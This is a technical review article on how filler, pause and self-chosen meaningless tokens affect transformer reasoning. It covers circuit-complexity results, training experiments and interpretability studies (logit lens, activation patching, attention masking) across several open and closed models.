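Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones, shows the difference. No AC⁰ circuit family can solve it, but a circuit with threshold gates can solve it in two layers. In the first layer, gate j outputs tⱼ = 1 if the string has at least j ones, and 0 otherwise. The sum t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − … is then 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number, which a gate in the second layer can test. The many gates in the first layer work in parallel, so the circuit needs only two sequential steps.

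A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Pfau and colleagues explain why adding filler tokens doesn't let it solve problems outside TC⁰. If a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size p(n) can simulate the transformer on n tokens, then adding nᵏ filler tokens increases the required size to p(n + nᵏ), which is still polynomial in n, and the depth stays constant.

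*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that padded transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰, which earlier work had left open. The proof uses the fact that any TC⁰ problem can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, with phrases such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions". For an input of length n, a formula with k variables has nᵏ possible assignments of positions to variables. Merrill and Sabharwal give each assignment its own padding token and evaluate the formula for all of them in parallel, using one layer for each level of nesting. Checking whether some three of 12 numbers add up to zero, for example, would use 12³ = 1,728 padding tokens, each of which checks one choice of three positions.

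Some problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, appear to lie outside TC⁰. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, no polynomial amount of filler lets a transformer of constant depth solve them for inputs of every length. With a chain of thought of polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including this one. Running the same block of layers repeatedly also adds depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that padding combined with about (log n)ᵈ repetitions yields exactly TCᵈ, the corresponding class of circuits with depth of order (log n)ᵈ. *Looped Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes padding, which enlarges the workspace, from recurrence, which adds sequential depth.

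Proving that padding adds anything is harder, because a transformer might already solve all of TC⁰ without it. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that padding does add power to models whose numbers have a constant number of bits. With padding, these models compute exactly AC⁰. The extra tokens represent the gates and wires of a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. Without padding, a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the model, and some functions in AC⁰ need larger circuits. This proof allows a separately designed model for each input length. When one simple procedure must generate all the models, London and Kanade prove a gap only for models of a given depth, and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens.

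For models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, they could not prove a gap, because the best lower bounds they had for TC⁰ circuits were far below the n² connections that attention already uses. It isn't obvious which case better describes a real model. Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often as few as eight or four, but their inputs are also limited in length, so those bits may be enough. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that precision and depth are the choices that matter most. The type of attention and the length of the vectors don't affect what a padded transformer can compute, as long as it has enough bits to tell the positions apart.

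These theorems show that empty positions can help in principle, but they can't explain the size of the gains in actual models. They concern inputs of growing length, and the number of padding tokens they require also grows quickly. London and Kanade note that a task may need orders of magnitude more pause tokens than input tokens, but Claude Opus 4.5 got most of its improvement on arithmetic from counting to 30. The proofs also use weights constructed by hand, so they don't show whether training would produce such weights.

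### Training models to use empty tokens

Pfau and colleagues tested this with a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) on a version of a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. The number of triples grows as the cube of the list's length, but a parallel method needs only one filler token, in this case a dot, per pair of strings. One layer adds a different pair at each dot. The next layer searches at each dot for a third string that brings the sum to zero, and the answer position then checks whether any of these searches succeeded.

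With 12 strings of three digits each, the model with dots reached 100% accuracy. The model without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps. With six strings, both versions could learn the task. When the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a model trained on 14 strings, it reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots, which is consistent with a method that needs each pair only once.

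The model learned this only from a particular kind of training data, in which half the examples contained dots and the other half contained a written chain listing the sum of every pair in a standard order. No entry in that chain depends on an earlier one, so the model could learn the pair sums from the written examples and then compute them at the dots. With dots alone, accuracy on 14 strings stayed at about 71% in all three runs. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains closer to human reasoning, which examine the second digits of a triple only if the first digits add up to zero. Models trained on these did no better with dots than without in eight of nine runs, and in the ninth the model did nearly as well without them.

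The 66% result doesn't rule out that a transformer of this size could solve the task without filler. Pfau and colleagues mention an earlier theoretical estimate that even a model with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items. They consider that estimate unrealistic because it ignores the limits of learning. By the same reasoning, their own result may show that filler makes a solution easier to learn rather than making one possible.

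The second task resembles a prompt whose instruction comes at the end. The model has to count the pairs that add up to zero, but all the digits have been shifted, and only the last input token identifies the shift. The filler repeats the input with a dot after each item, so it is redundant rather than strictly empty. The best of five runs in each condition reached 78.7% accuracy without filler, 93.6% with it and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

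London and Kanade ran a similar experiment with parity, using a two-layer model and strings of 20 to 300 bits. None of their models beat chance when trained on the final answer alone, so they added hints. The model with pause tokens learned to use those positions to predict the outputs of the threshold gates described above. An ordinary causal model without pause tokens fell to chance by 100 bits. A model without the causal mask stayed nearly perfect up to almost 200 bits, and the model with pause tokens did better still. Part of its advantage may come from the hints, because the ordinary causal model was trained with a different kind, the parity of the string so far. But the result without the mask suggests that the small number of positions with access to the whole input also limits accuracy.

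Goyal and colleagues tried the idea on ordinary language. They trained models with 130 million and one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, inserting a special pause token at random places so that pauses made up 10% of each sequence. The models never had to predict the pauses. For each downstream task, they then fine-tuned the models with 10 or 50 pauses between the prompt and the answer, and reported the better result. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and by 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on the school math problems of GSM8K. This pattern fits the explanation, since extra width should help more with searching a passage than with several dependent calculations. However, a model this weak at mathematics is a poor test of whether width helps less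 with dependent calculations.

Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller and less consistent gains, and lowered the score on GSM8K. Adding rows of periods to a normally trained model's input gave no gains. When the researchers included pauses in the initial training but left them out afterwards, only two tasks clearly improved, so most of the benefit came from having the pauses available at answer time. Goyal and colleagues suspect that normal training makes a model reach its answer quickly, and that later training can't easily undo this. The smaller model improved on fewer tasks, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to compute different things at the additional positions.

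Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They let the model choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled on NATO alphabet words, colours and fruits within about 30 training steps. But it scored only about one point higher than without filler, even when one correct answer in eight attempts counted as a success. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, also failed.

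This makes the gains in Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 more surprising, since neither is known to have been trained with filler. Pfau and colleagues expected adding whole numbers to be too simple a task for large models to benefit from filler, but the later results on arithmetic contradict that expectation. The training experiments show that models can learn to use empty positions, but they don't explain how these large models came to do so.

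### Meaningless tokens that the model chooses

In other experiments, the model itself writes intermediate text that looks meaningless and can differ from one problem to the next. Such text can provide computational depth as well as width.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace (the step-by-step record of A*, a standard search algorithm) and a correct path. For a second model, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

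On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 83.3%, and a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. With a second type of training maze, shuffled traces led to 89.1% accuracy and correct traces to 56.2%. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a trace that was a valid search of the maze they were given. When the training data mixed the two kinds of trace, a small share of shuffled traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

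A large gain therefore doesn't require a correct trace, but the experiment can't show where the gain comes from. The traces are thousands of tokens long, and each written token feeds into the next pass, so the model could use them to carry information in a code unrelated to their apparent meaning. The model trained on paths alone also had far fewer tokens to learn from. A fairer test of extra width would be to train another model with the same trace for every maze.

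Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, deliberately train a model to reason in such a code, which they call abstract chain of thought. They add 64 new tokens with no prior meaning to the model's vocabulary and let it write up to 128 of them before it answers. In the first stage of training, the new tokens can attend to a written solution but the answer can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce these tokens from the question alone, and reinforcement learning refines the result.

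Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, solved 90.8% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, using an average of 144 tokens per reply. After comparable training with reasoning in words, it solved 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens. Choosing one token out of 64 can convey six bits, so a sequence of 128 can pass up to 768 bits back to the bottom layer, whereas a row of dots passes none. In a separate test, scrambling the order of the tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%.

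Ramji and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with pause tokens, and it scored 78.6%, below the original model's 82.4%. The original model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, including its working, whereas the replies with pauses averaged 142 tokens, nearly all of them pauses. The experiment therefore compares pauses with written reasoning, so it is not good evidence that pauses do harm. The lower score is expected given the difference in computational depth.

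### What the explanation predicts

If filler helps by supplying extra computation, it has to come after the part of the question that the computation uses. It did in every case where Brauer and colleagues measured a gain. Goyal and colleagues found that pauses mostly worked better after the prompt than before it. This is weaker evidence because training adjusts a pause token's vector, so a trained token at the start can act as a kind of instruction.

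The filler positions must also be able to attend to the question. Blocking this attention while leaving the tokens in place should therefore remove any gain that comes from extra computation on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked it in Qwen3 on multiplication without worked examples, the gain remained, so it must have had another cause in that setting.

This explanation also predicts that filler will help most when a problem splits into parts that the model can work on at the same time, and won't help once the necessary chain of steps is too long for the model's layers. Brauer and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because DeepSeek V3 gained the most from filler on their systems of equations, where each step depends on the one before.

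The contradiction is less serious than it looks because the chain is short. Finding the first variable, multiplying, subtracting, multiplying again and adding a constant may fit within 60 layers, in which case depth does not limit the model. Without filler, a few columns must both find the right variables among the distractors and do all the arithmetic. More columns could do some of that work, leaving more layers for the chain.

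Width can also replace depth more directly. Suppose the result of the first step is a number from 0 to 99. A hundred columns could each carry out the second step for one of these values while another column computes the first step, and the answer position would then only have to select the right result. A problem that a person would solve step by step may therefore have a parallel solution. A cleaner test would use increasingly long chains of steps with few possible shortcuts, and check whether the benefit of filler disappears at a length that depends on the number of layers.

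## What the model computes while reading filler

When a model's weights are public, researchers can test whether it works on the question at the filler positions, which accuracy scores can't show. They can record every vector the model computes, change some of them and let the forward pass continue. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and found strong signs that both models work on the question at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues did it with Qwen3 235B and found at least one gain that must have another cause.

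### From question to filler to answer

Attention weights are the easiest thing to record. Researchers can separately add up the attention weights from any position to the question, the filler and the rest of the prompt, then combine these totals across a layer's heads, which are parallel copies of attention with their own queries, keys and values. Brauer and colleagues did this for 100 one-fact problems, such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death.

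At the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer, 70% to 90% of the attention goes to the instructions and the worked examples. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question gets only 3% to 4% in that layer, while the filler gets 13% if it is ten dots long and 18% if it is a hundred. Between 5% and 12% of the dots' attention goes to the question in the middle layers, and about a fifth of the late dots' attention goes to earlier dots. A route from the question through the filler to the answer thus largely replaces the direct route.

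These figures show where the model's attention goes, but not what information it carries. A hundred dots would draw some attention away from the question even if their vectors contained nothing useful.

### One addition problem, layer by layer

The logit lens gives a view of what the vectors contain. At the top layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix W, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector h from a lower layer:

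lens(h) = softmax( W × norm(h) )

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. The result is roughly the list of tokens the model would rank highest if the remaining layers did nothing. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already used this method on transformers trained with filler, and reported recovering the reasoning characters that the filler had replaced.

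The logit lens assumes that lower layers represent tokens in the same way as the top layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), this is reasonable for late layers but not for early ones. The paper proposes a correction called the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies h by a matrix that estimates how a small change in h's layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Brauer and colleagues tried both lenses on DeepSeek V3. The values they were looking for were clearest at the same positions and layers with both, and the success rates differed by at most two points.

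In this example, the question about the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) is followed by the label "Filler:", ten dots and the word "Answer:". DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly in this set-up. For those 244, Brauer and colleagues checked which number the lens ranked highest at each position and layer. They published totals over many such questions, not readings for the tungsten and carbon question, so the numbers in this example illustrate what typically happens.

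The first atomic number (74 in this example) is clearest at the "Filler:" label, where the added text begins. It was the top number there in 78.7% of the problems at layer 50. The second (6) is clearest at one of the dots, where it was the top number in 57.8% of problems at layer 51. The sum (80) is clearest at the position where the model must answer, where it was the top number in 88.5% of problems at layer 59.

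The two facts appear in different columns at almost the same height, which is consistent with the model looking them up in parallel. The sum appears last, in a column with access to both. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 also forms the sum at the answer position when it answers correctly, but the two atomic numbers are only faintly visible and don't appear in separate places.

When the model answers wrongly, 74 and 6 usually still appear but 80 does not. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings over all the filler positions and looked at the two highest-ranked numbers. The sum was one of them in 21.7% of the correctly answered problems but only 2.0% of the others. The two atomic numbers were the top two in 34.0% of the correct cases and 55.4% of the wrong ones, probably because the sum did not displace either of them. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The missing sum is not very informative by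 itself, because late layers near the answer mostly reflect what the model is about to output. But the presence of both atomic numbers suggests that the model retrieved them and failed to add them.

On some questions about capital cities, Kimi K2 failed at the earlier step of finding the city. The city's name was among the top two words in 57.5% of correct cases and 41.6% of wrong ones.

On the systems of equations, the lens can show a longer chain of intermediate values. One sample problem sets bec = 50, defines cad as twice bec minus 21, and asks for twice cad minus 29. The model must compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129. Brauer and colleagues compared three conditions on 500 such problems each. Without filler, the values appeared in order at successively higher layers of the answer column. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When the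 model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where it was written. Filler computation therefore looks like an ordinary forward pass spread over more columns, as the width argument predicts. However, the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude in this way, but Brauer and colleagues can't because its weights are not public. The Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", which is much like filler here. Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "nine" in the middle layers, then "seven", and finally the next piece of the word. This shows that Claude can calculate at positions where it is writing unrelated text, but the researchers did not test whether the extra positions made its answers more accurate.

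### Transplanting the filler

A value can be present in a vector without affecting the answer. To test whether it does, researchers replace some of the model's activations with those from another run and see how the output changes. This is called activation patching. A simpler, related method changes one component of a vector. For example, Claude answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

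Brauer and colleagues patched the KV cache between runs on two questions. For example, the target question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor question for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. They ran the model on both, replaced the keys and values at the target's filler dots with the donor's in every layer, and let the model answer with the Mozart question still in the prompt.

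Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of pairs where it had solved the donor's question but not the target's.

A full swap in 13% of cases is stronger evidence than it may appear, because the transplant changes only part of what the model can use. The target's question is still in the prompt, and the answer position can attend to it directly, so the model gets information about both Mozart and silicon. If the transplant merely damaged the computation, the model would make more mistakes, but there would be no reason to expect 107 more than other wrong numbers. For 107 in particular to become more likely, information about silicon must reach the answer, and only the transplanted dots could supply it.

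By the same reasoning, these dots differ from an attention sink, a position that absorbs spare attention without passing on information. A sink would store much the same keys and values regardless of the question, so transplanting them would have little effect.

Brauer and colleagues tested the systems of equations on 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but different values for the middle variable. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most changes were to some other number.

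The researchers also tested whether it matters which dots they transplant in the two-fact task. Each pair of questions shared one element and differed in the other. With 50 dots, the added text covered 53 positions, and the lens had often shown the first atomic number at 12 of them. Transplanting all 53 moved the donor's answer up 70 places, from rank 88 to 18. Transplanting only those 12 moved it up 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 and never produced a full swap. For the second atomic number, 16 positions gave 85% of the full effect. This is the best evidence that the lens readings reflect something the model uses. It also counters the objection that any disturbance of the filler might make the donor's answer more likely, because transplanting the 41 positions had much less effect than transplanting the 12.

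The transplants don't show where the addition happens, since the donor's dots could supply either the fact or the finished sum. They also don't measure how much of the improvement depends on the dots' contents. A model might route information through the filler simply because the filler is there, and do just as well without it.

In some models, even extra positions trained for reasoning may have little effect on the answer. For example, certain models that answer questions about images first produce latent tokens, which are vectors meant to support visual reasoning. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such designs and, in each, found at least one way to replace these vectors with uninformative ones while keeping accuracy about the same. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), replacing them with random noise also made almost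 no difference.

### Reading the values without knowing what to look for

In the tests above, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values from the filler positions without that knowledge. They applied the logit lens in layers 30 to 60 and gave each token a score:

score(token) = sum over layers and filler positions of [ P(token in this problem) − average P(token over all problems) ]

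Subtracting the average removes much of what the prompts share. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens, but not the question, to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked which number or thing the model had been working with. One list begins with the Chinese character for boron and also contains "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "uranium". These tokens suggest boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93.

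The table shows how often the correct value, or both values on the two-fact task, ranked in the top two. It covers only problems the model answered correctly.

| Task and model | Tokens alone (%) | With Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
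| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| Systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

When Brauer and colleagues gave Sonnet the list from a different problem, it was right only about 1% of the time, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. But its knowledge of chemistry did help. When they removed all the words, its score for DeepSeek V3 on two atomic numbers fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases, presumably by working them out from the names of the elements.

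Those names are in the question, so finding "boron" at a dot shows that information from the question has reached the dot, but not that the model has looked up the number 5. For this task, the numbers alone are better evidence of a lookup. Both were among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 76.5% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 94.5% of Kimi K2's. The letter task doesn't have this problem when it asks about a capital, because the question names the country or state and the model has to supply the city.

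The systems of equations give the clearest result, because their made-up variable names give Sonnet no useful information. The value of the middle variable (79 in the sample problem) was among the top five numbers in 95% of cases, and its multiple (158) in 86%. The starting value (50) was among them in only 22%, even though it appears in the prompt. If the dots held only copies of numbers from the question, the starting value should have been the easiest to find.

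### Order, patching and probes in Qwen3

Baherwani and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3 235B as it counted the variables in a piece of code. They compared filler made of animal names, which raised accuracy a lot on this task, with filler made of Fibonacci numbers, which raised it only a little. Every prompt had ten worked examples and 100 filler tokens.

The order of mixed filler mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The early filler tokens matter more, possibly because causal attention lets them affect all the later ones.

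They then ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and patched in the residual stream from a run with animal names, at all the filler positions but in one layer at a time. They measured

recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy)

so that 1 means the patch closes the whole gap. Recovery was between 0.93 and 1.14 at the layers they tested from 0 to 30. It then fell to 0.79 at layer 40 and 0.40 at layer 60, and was slightly negative from layer 70 upwards. Patching a single position had no meaningful effect.

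Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. However, the residual stream at layer 0 contains little besides the identity of each token, so patching it there is nearly the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names in the prompt, and recovery had to be close to 1. The decline after layer 30 is more informative. A patch at layer 60 comes too late to change what the answer position has already read from the filler in lower layers. The decline therefore suggests that most of the information the model needs from the filler reaches the answer position somewhere between layers 30 and 70. It does not show whether that information is a partial result or merely steers the rest of the computation, a possibility that Baherwani and colleagues also raise.

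Linear probes address that question more directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, in this case the correct count, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the whole filler and trained a separate probe for each layer they examined. At layer 0, the probes scored 20%, the same as guessing, as expected because the filler is the same for every problem. At layer 75, the probe scored 70.0% with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56.0% for a prompt without filler.

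Any probe score above 20% at the filler positions must reflect information that came from the question through attention. So Qwen3 gathers information about the code at those positions, and gathers more with the kind of filler that helps more. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained on the correct answers and may combine traces that the model doesn't use.

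### Blocking the filler's view of the question

If filler helps because the model works on the question while reading the filler, then blocking attention from the filler tokens to the question should remove the gain. Researchers can block it with an extra attention mask.

Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 on four-digit multiplication, using counting as filler and no worked examples. They ran 1,000 problems in each condition and blocked the filler from different parts of the prompt, with these results in per cent:

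| What the filler could not attend to | No filler | Filler | Filler, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier text | 57.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| All earlier text, separate run | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| The question | 42.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| Other filler tokens | 42.0 | 50.8 | 48.1 |
| The system prompt | 40.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 |

The first row's baseline is about 15 points higher than the others, and Baherwani and colleagues do not explain why, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Within each row, filler raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.8 points, and blocking removed little or none of that gain. The largest loss, 2.7 points, came from blocking the filler tokens from one another.

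When the filler can't attend to any earlier text, its vectors depend only on the filler tokens and their positions. The counting produces the same keys and values whether the problem is 4,817 × 2,936 or 1,204 × 7,751, apart from small differences if one prompt is a few tokens longer. These keys and values can't contain a partial product or anything else about the two numbers. The answer position can attend to the question directly with or without filler. This gain therefore can't have come from computation on the question at the filler positions.

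Filler that is the same for every problem can still change the answer. It takes attention away from other parts of the prompt, adds the same kind of content to the answer position's residual stream each time, and moves the answer further from the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the change in attention or position is responsible. The filler might also signal that a bare number should follow, which would matter most when the prompt has no examples. A shift in activations is also possible, although Shi and colleagues proposed it to explain the effect of tokens placed before the question. The masking test doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

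The result also holds when the prompt includes worked examples. With ten examples and random numbers as filler, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.0%, and it was 67.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question. Accuracy fell back to the baseline when the filler could attend to all earlier text except the system prompt. That drop was probably chance, because accuracy was 68.4% when the filler couldn't attend to any earlier text.

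### Which explanation fits which task

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different models and tasks. Extra computation is the better explanation for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on recalled facts, and for DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations. The intermediate values appear at the filler positions, and DeepSeek V3's answer changes when researchers replace them. The evidence doesn't include the masking test on these models. If DeepSeek V3 kept its 30-point gain on the systems of equations when the dots couldn't attend to the equations, the decoded values would be real but would explain little of the gain.

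Some general effect of the added tokens is enough to explain Qwen3's gain on multiplication. Its results on variable counting could be explained by either such an effect or extra computation. The probes favour extra computation, but Baherwani and colleagues applied the masks only to multiplication.

For Claude Opus 4.5, outside researchers' best evidence comes from changing where the filler goes. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" after the question, and accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 52.5% on arithmetic. When they put the same filler before the question, accuracy stayed close to the baselines, at 73.4% on multiplication and 44.2% on arithmetic. We would expect this pattern if the model used the filler for extra computation. However, a cue might also work better just before the answer, so this test provides weaker evidence than a masking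 experiment would.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate steps are single numbers or names, and they limit their claims to such tasks. The logit lens can only find what matches an entry in the vocabulary. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits and takes up several tokens, so the lens would show fragments of it at best. It also misses computation in the attention pattern, or in directions of the residual stream that don't correspond to any token. When Anthropic's researchers swapped one concept for another in Claude's vectors, the swaps worked less reliably with words for small numbers than with countries, months or animals, possibly because Claude calculates with numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

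On a competition problem, the useful intermediate result might be a choice of method or a partly finished count that no single word expresses. The model might therefore still be working on the problem even if the lens found nothing at the filler positions.

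## Meaningless tokens placed before the question

Under causal attention, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the model can't use filler placed before a question to work on that question. Any gain from such filler must have another cause, and the masking test on Qwen3 has already shown that useless tokens can help in some other way.

### Slashes before a mathematics problem

Shi and colleagues inserted a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question. They tested six models on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and averaged five tests per model. These are the scores in per cent:

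| Model | MATH-500, plain | MATH-500, slashes | Gain | AIME, plain | AIME, slashes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | 65.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | 17.5 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | 74.6 | +2.3 | 23.1 | 23.3 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | 53.1 | +0.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 42.1 | +2.6 | 7.8 | 12.3 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.8 | 42.1 | +0.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 | +2.0 |
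| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.3 | 81.7 | +0.4 | 17.6 | 22.8 | +5.2 |

All twelve scores rose, by an average of 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on AIME. On MATH-500, the three models specialised in mathematics gained 2.0 to 2.6 points, while the others gained less than half a point.

These models wrote out their reasoning. The system prompt told them to solve the problem carefully and put the final answer in a box, and the sample replies work through numbered steps. Extra positions are of little use to a model that already writes hundreds of tokens, but a small disturbance at the start can change the reasoning that follows. One sample problem asks for the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶. Without slashes, the model wrote a short Python program, made up the program's output and got the wrong answer. With slashes, it expanded the expression by hand and reached the correct answer, 13,535.

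The effect of the slashes depends on their position. In one test on MATH-500, the model scored 72.4% without slashes and 75.0% with slashes between the system prompt and the question. Its score fell to 69.6% when the slashes were at the very start and 51.2% when they were at a random place. It scored 0% when they were at the end of the input, because it continued the row of slashes. Filler after the question helped Claude Opus 4.5 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, but those prompts included worked examples that showed the model what to do next.

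Shi and colleagues also varied the length of the row from 0 to 70 tokens. Short rows mostly helped, though the scores fluctuated, and accuracy dropped sharply when the row was too long. Repeating the word "he" 55 times also helped, so the added token doesn't have to be a symbol. Question marks raised DeepSeek-Math's MATH-500 score from 39.6% to 43.4% but lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 63.6% to 58.2%.

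### From attention to activations

The activation-shift explanation starts with the softmax. Consider one token of the question in the first layer. Let Z be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores for the tokens it could already attend to, and R the same sum for the slashes. Adding the slashes increases the denominator from Z to Z + R, so every old weight shrinks by the factor λ = Z / (Z + R). The slashes' own values enter the sum as a second term:

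new output = λ × old output + bias

This step is algebra. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a study of random vectors added to prompts, derives the same split for a single attention head. If the slashes are identical tokens, they share one value vector v in the first layer, so the bias is (1 − λ)v. If they receive a tenth of the attention, λ is 0.9, and the new output is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times v.

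The formula leaves some things out. The factor λ differs between heads and positions. The slashes also move the question further from the system prompt, and in many models attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. From the second layer on, the question's vectors have changed, so the "old output" is no longer what the model would have computed without slashes.

Shi and colleagues found that attention to the original tokens fell in selected first-layer heads of three models, mostly at the highest peaks. Each slash received very little attention. They found no regular pattern in the second and third layers of the Qwen model.

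The attention output then joins the residual stream, which the model rescales and passes to the first feedforward network. Here Shi and colleagues argue that both λ and the bias widen the spread of the network's inputs. For a change Δλ, they write the variance of one input z as

new variance ≈ old variance + 2 Cov(z, g) Δλ + Var(g) Δλ²

where g is the rate at which z changes with λ. The last term is always positive. But slashes lower λ, so Δλ is negative, and the middle term can reduce the variance. Their proof guarantees an increase only if the size of Δλ exceeds 2|Cov(z, g)| / Var(g), and they don't show that it does.

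The derivation assumes the bias is random noise that averages zero and is independent of the attention output. This conflicts with the paper's earlier description, in which the identical slashes push all tokens in roughly the same direction. Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the spread among them, and multiplying their outputs by 0.9 reduces the variance to 81% of what it was, so the simple formula on its own predicts a narrower spread in the attention output. Differences in λ between tokens, or the rescaling that follows, could still widen the spread of the network's inputs, but the derivation doesn't establish this.

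The network next applies an activation function φ, which turns inputs near zero into outputs near zero. If the inputs do spread out, a standard approximation implies that the average output rises by about ½ φ″(z) times the added variance and that fewer outputs stay close to zero. Shi and colleagues found that near-zero activations were less common and large ones more common after the transformation in the first layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. This is direct evidence that the shift occurs, though the argument for why it occurs is weak.

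The idea that the shift leads to better answers is a hypothesis. In the MATH-500 problems, digits, operators and conjunctions have a larger share of near-zero activations than other tokens. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model represents these tokens too weakly and that stronger activations help it reason. However, a near-zero activation isn't necessarily a fault, because a unit that responds to a particular pattern should stay near zero when the pattern is absent.

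### Changing the activations directly

To test their account, Shi and colleagues built the Activation Redistribution Module (ARM), which changes the activations without adding tokens. It operates just after the activation function in the first feedforward network. ARM sets a threshold based on how widely the activations typically vary, then pushes each activation that is closer to zero than the threshold away from zero by a random amount, keeping its sign.

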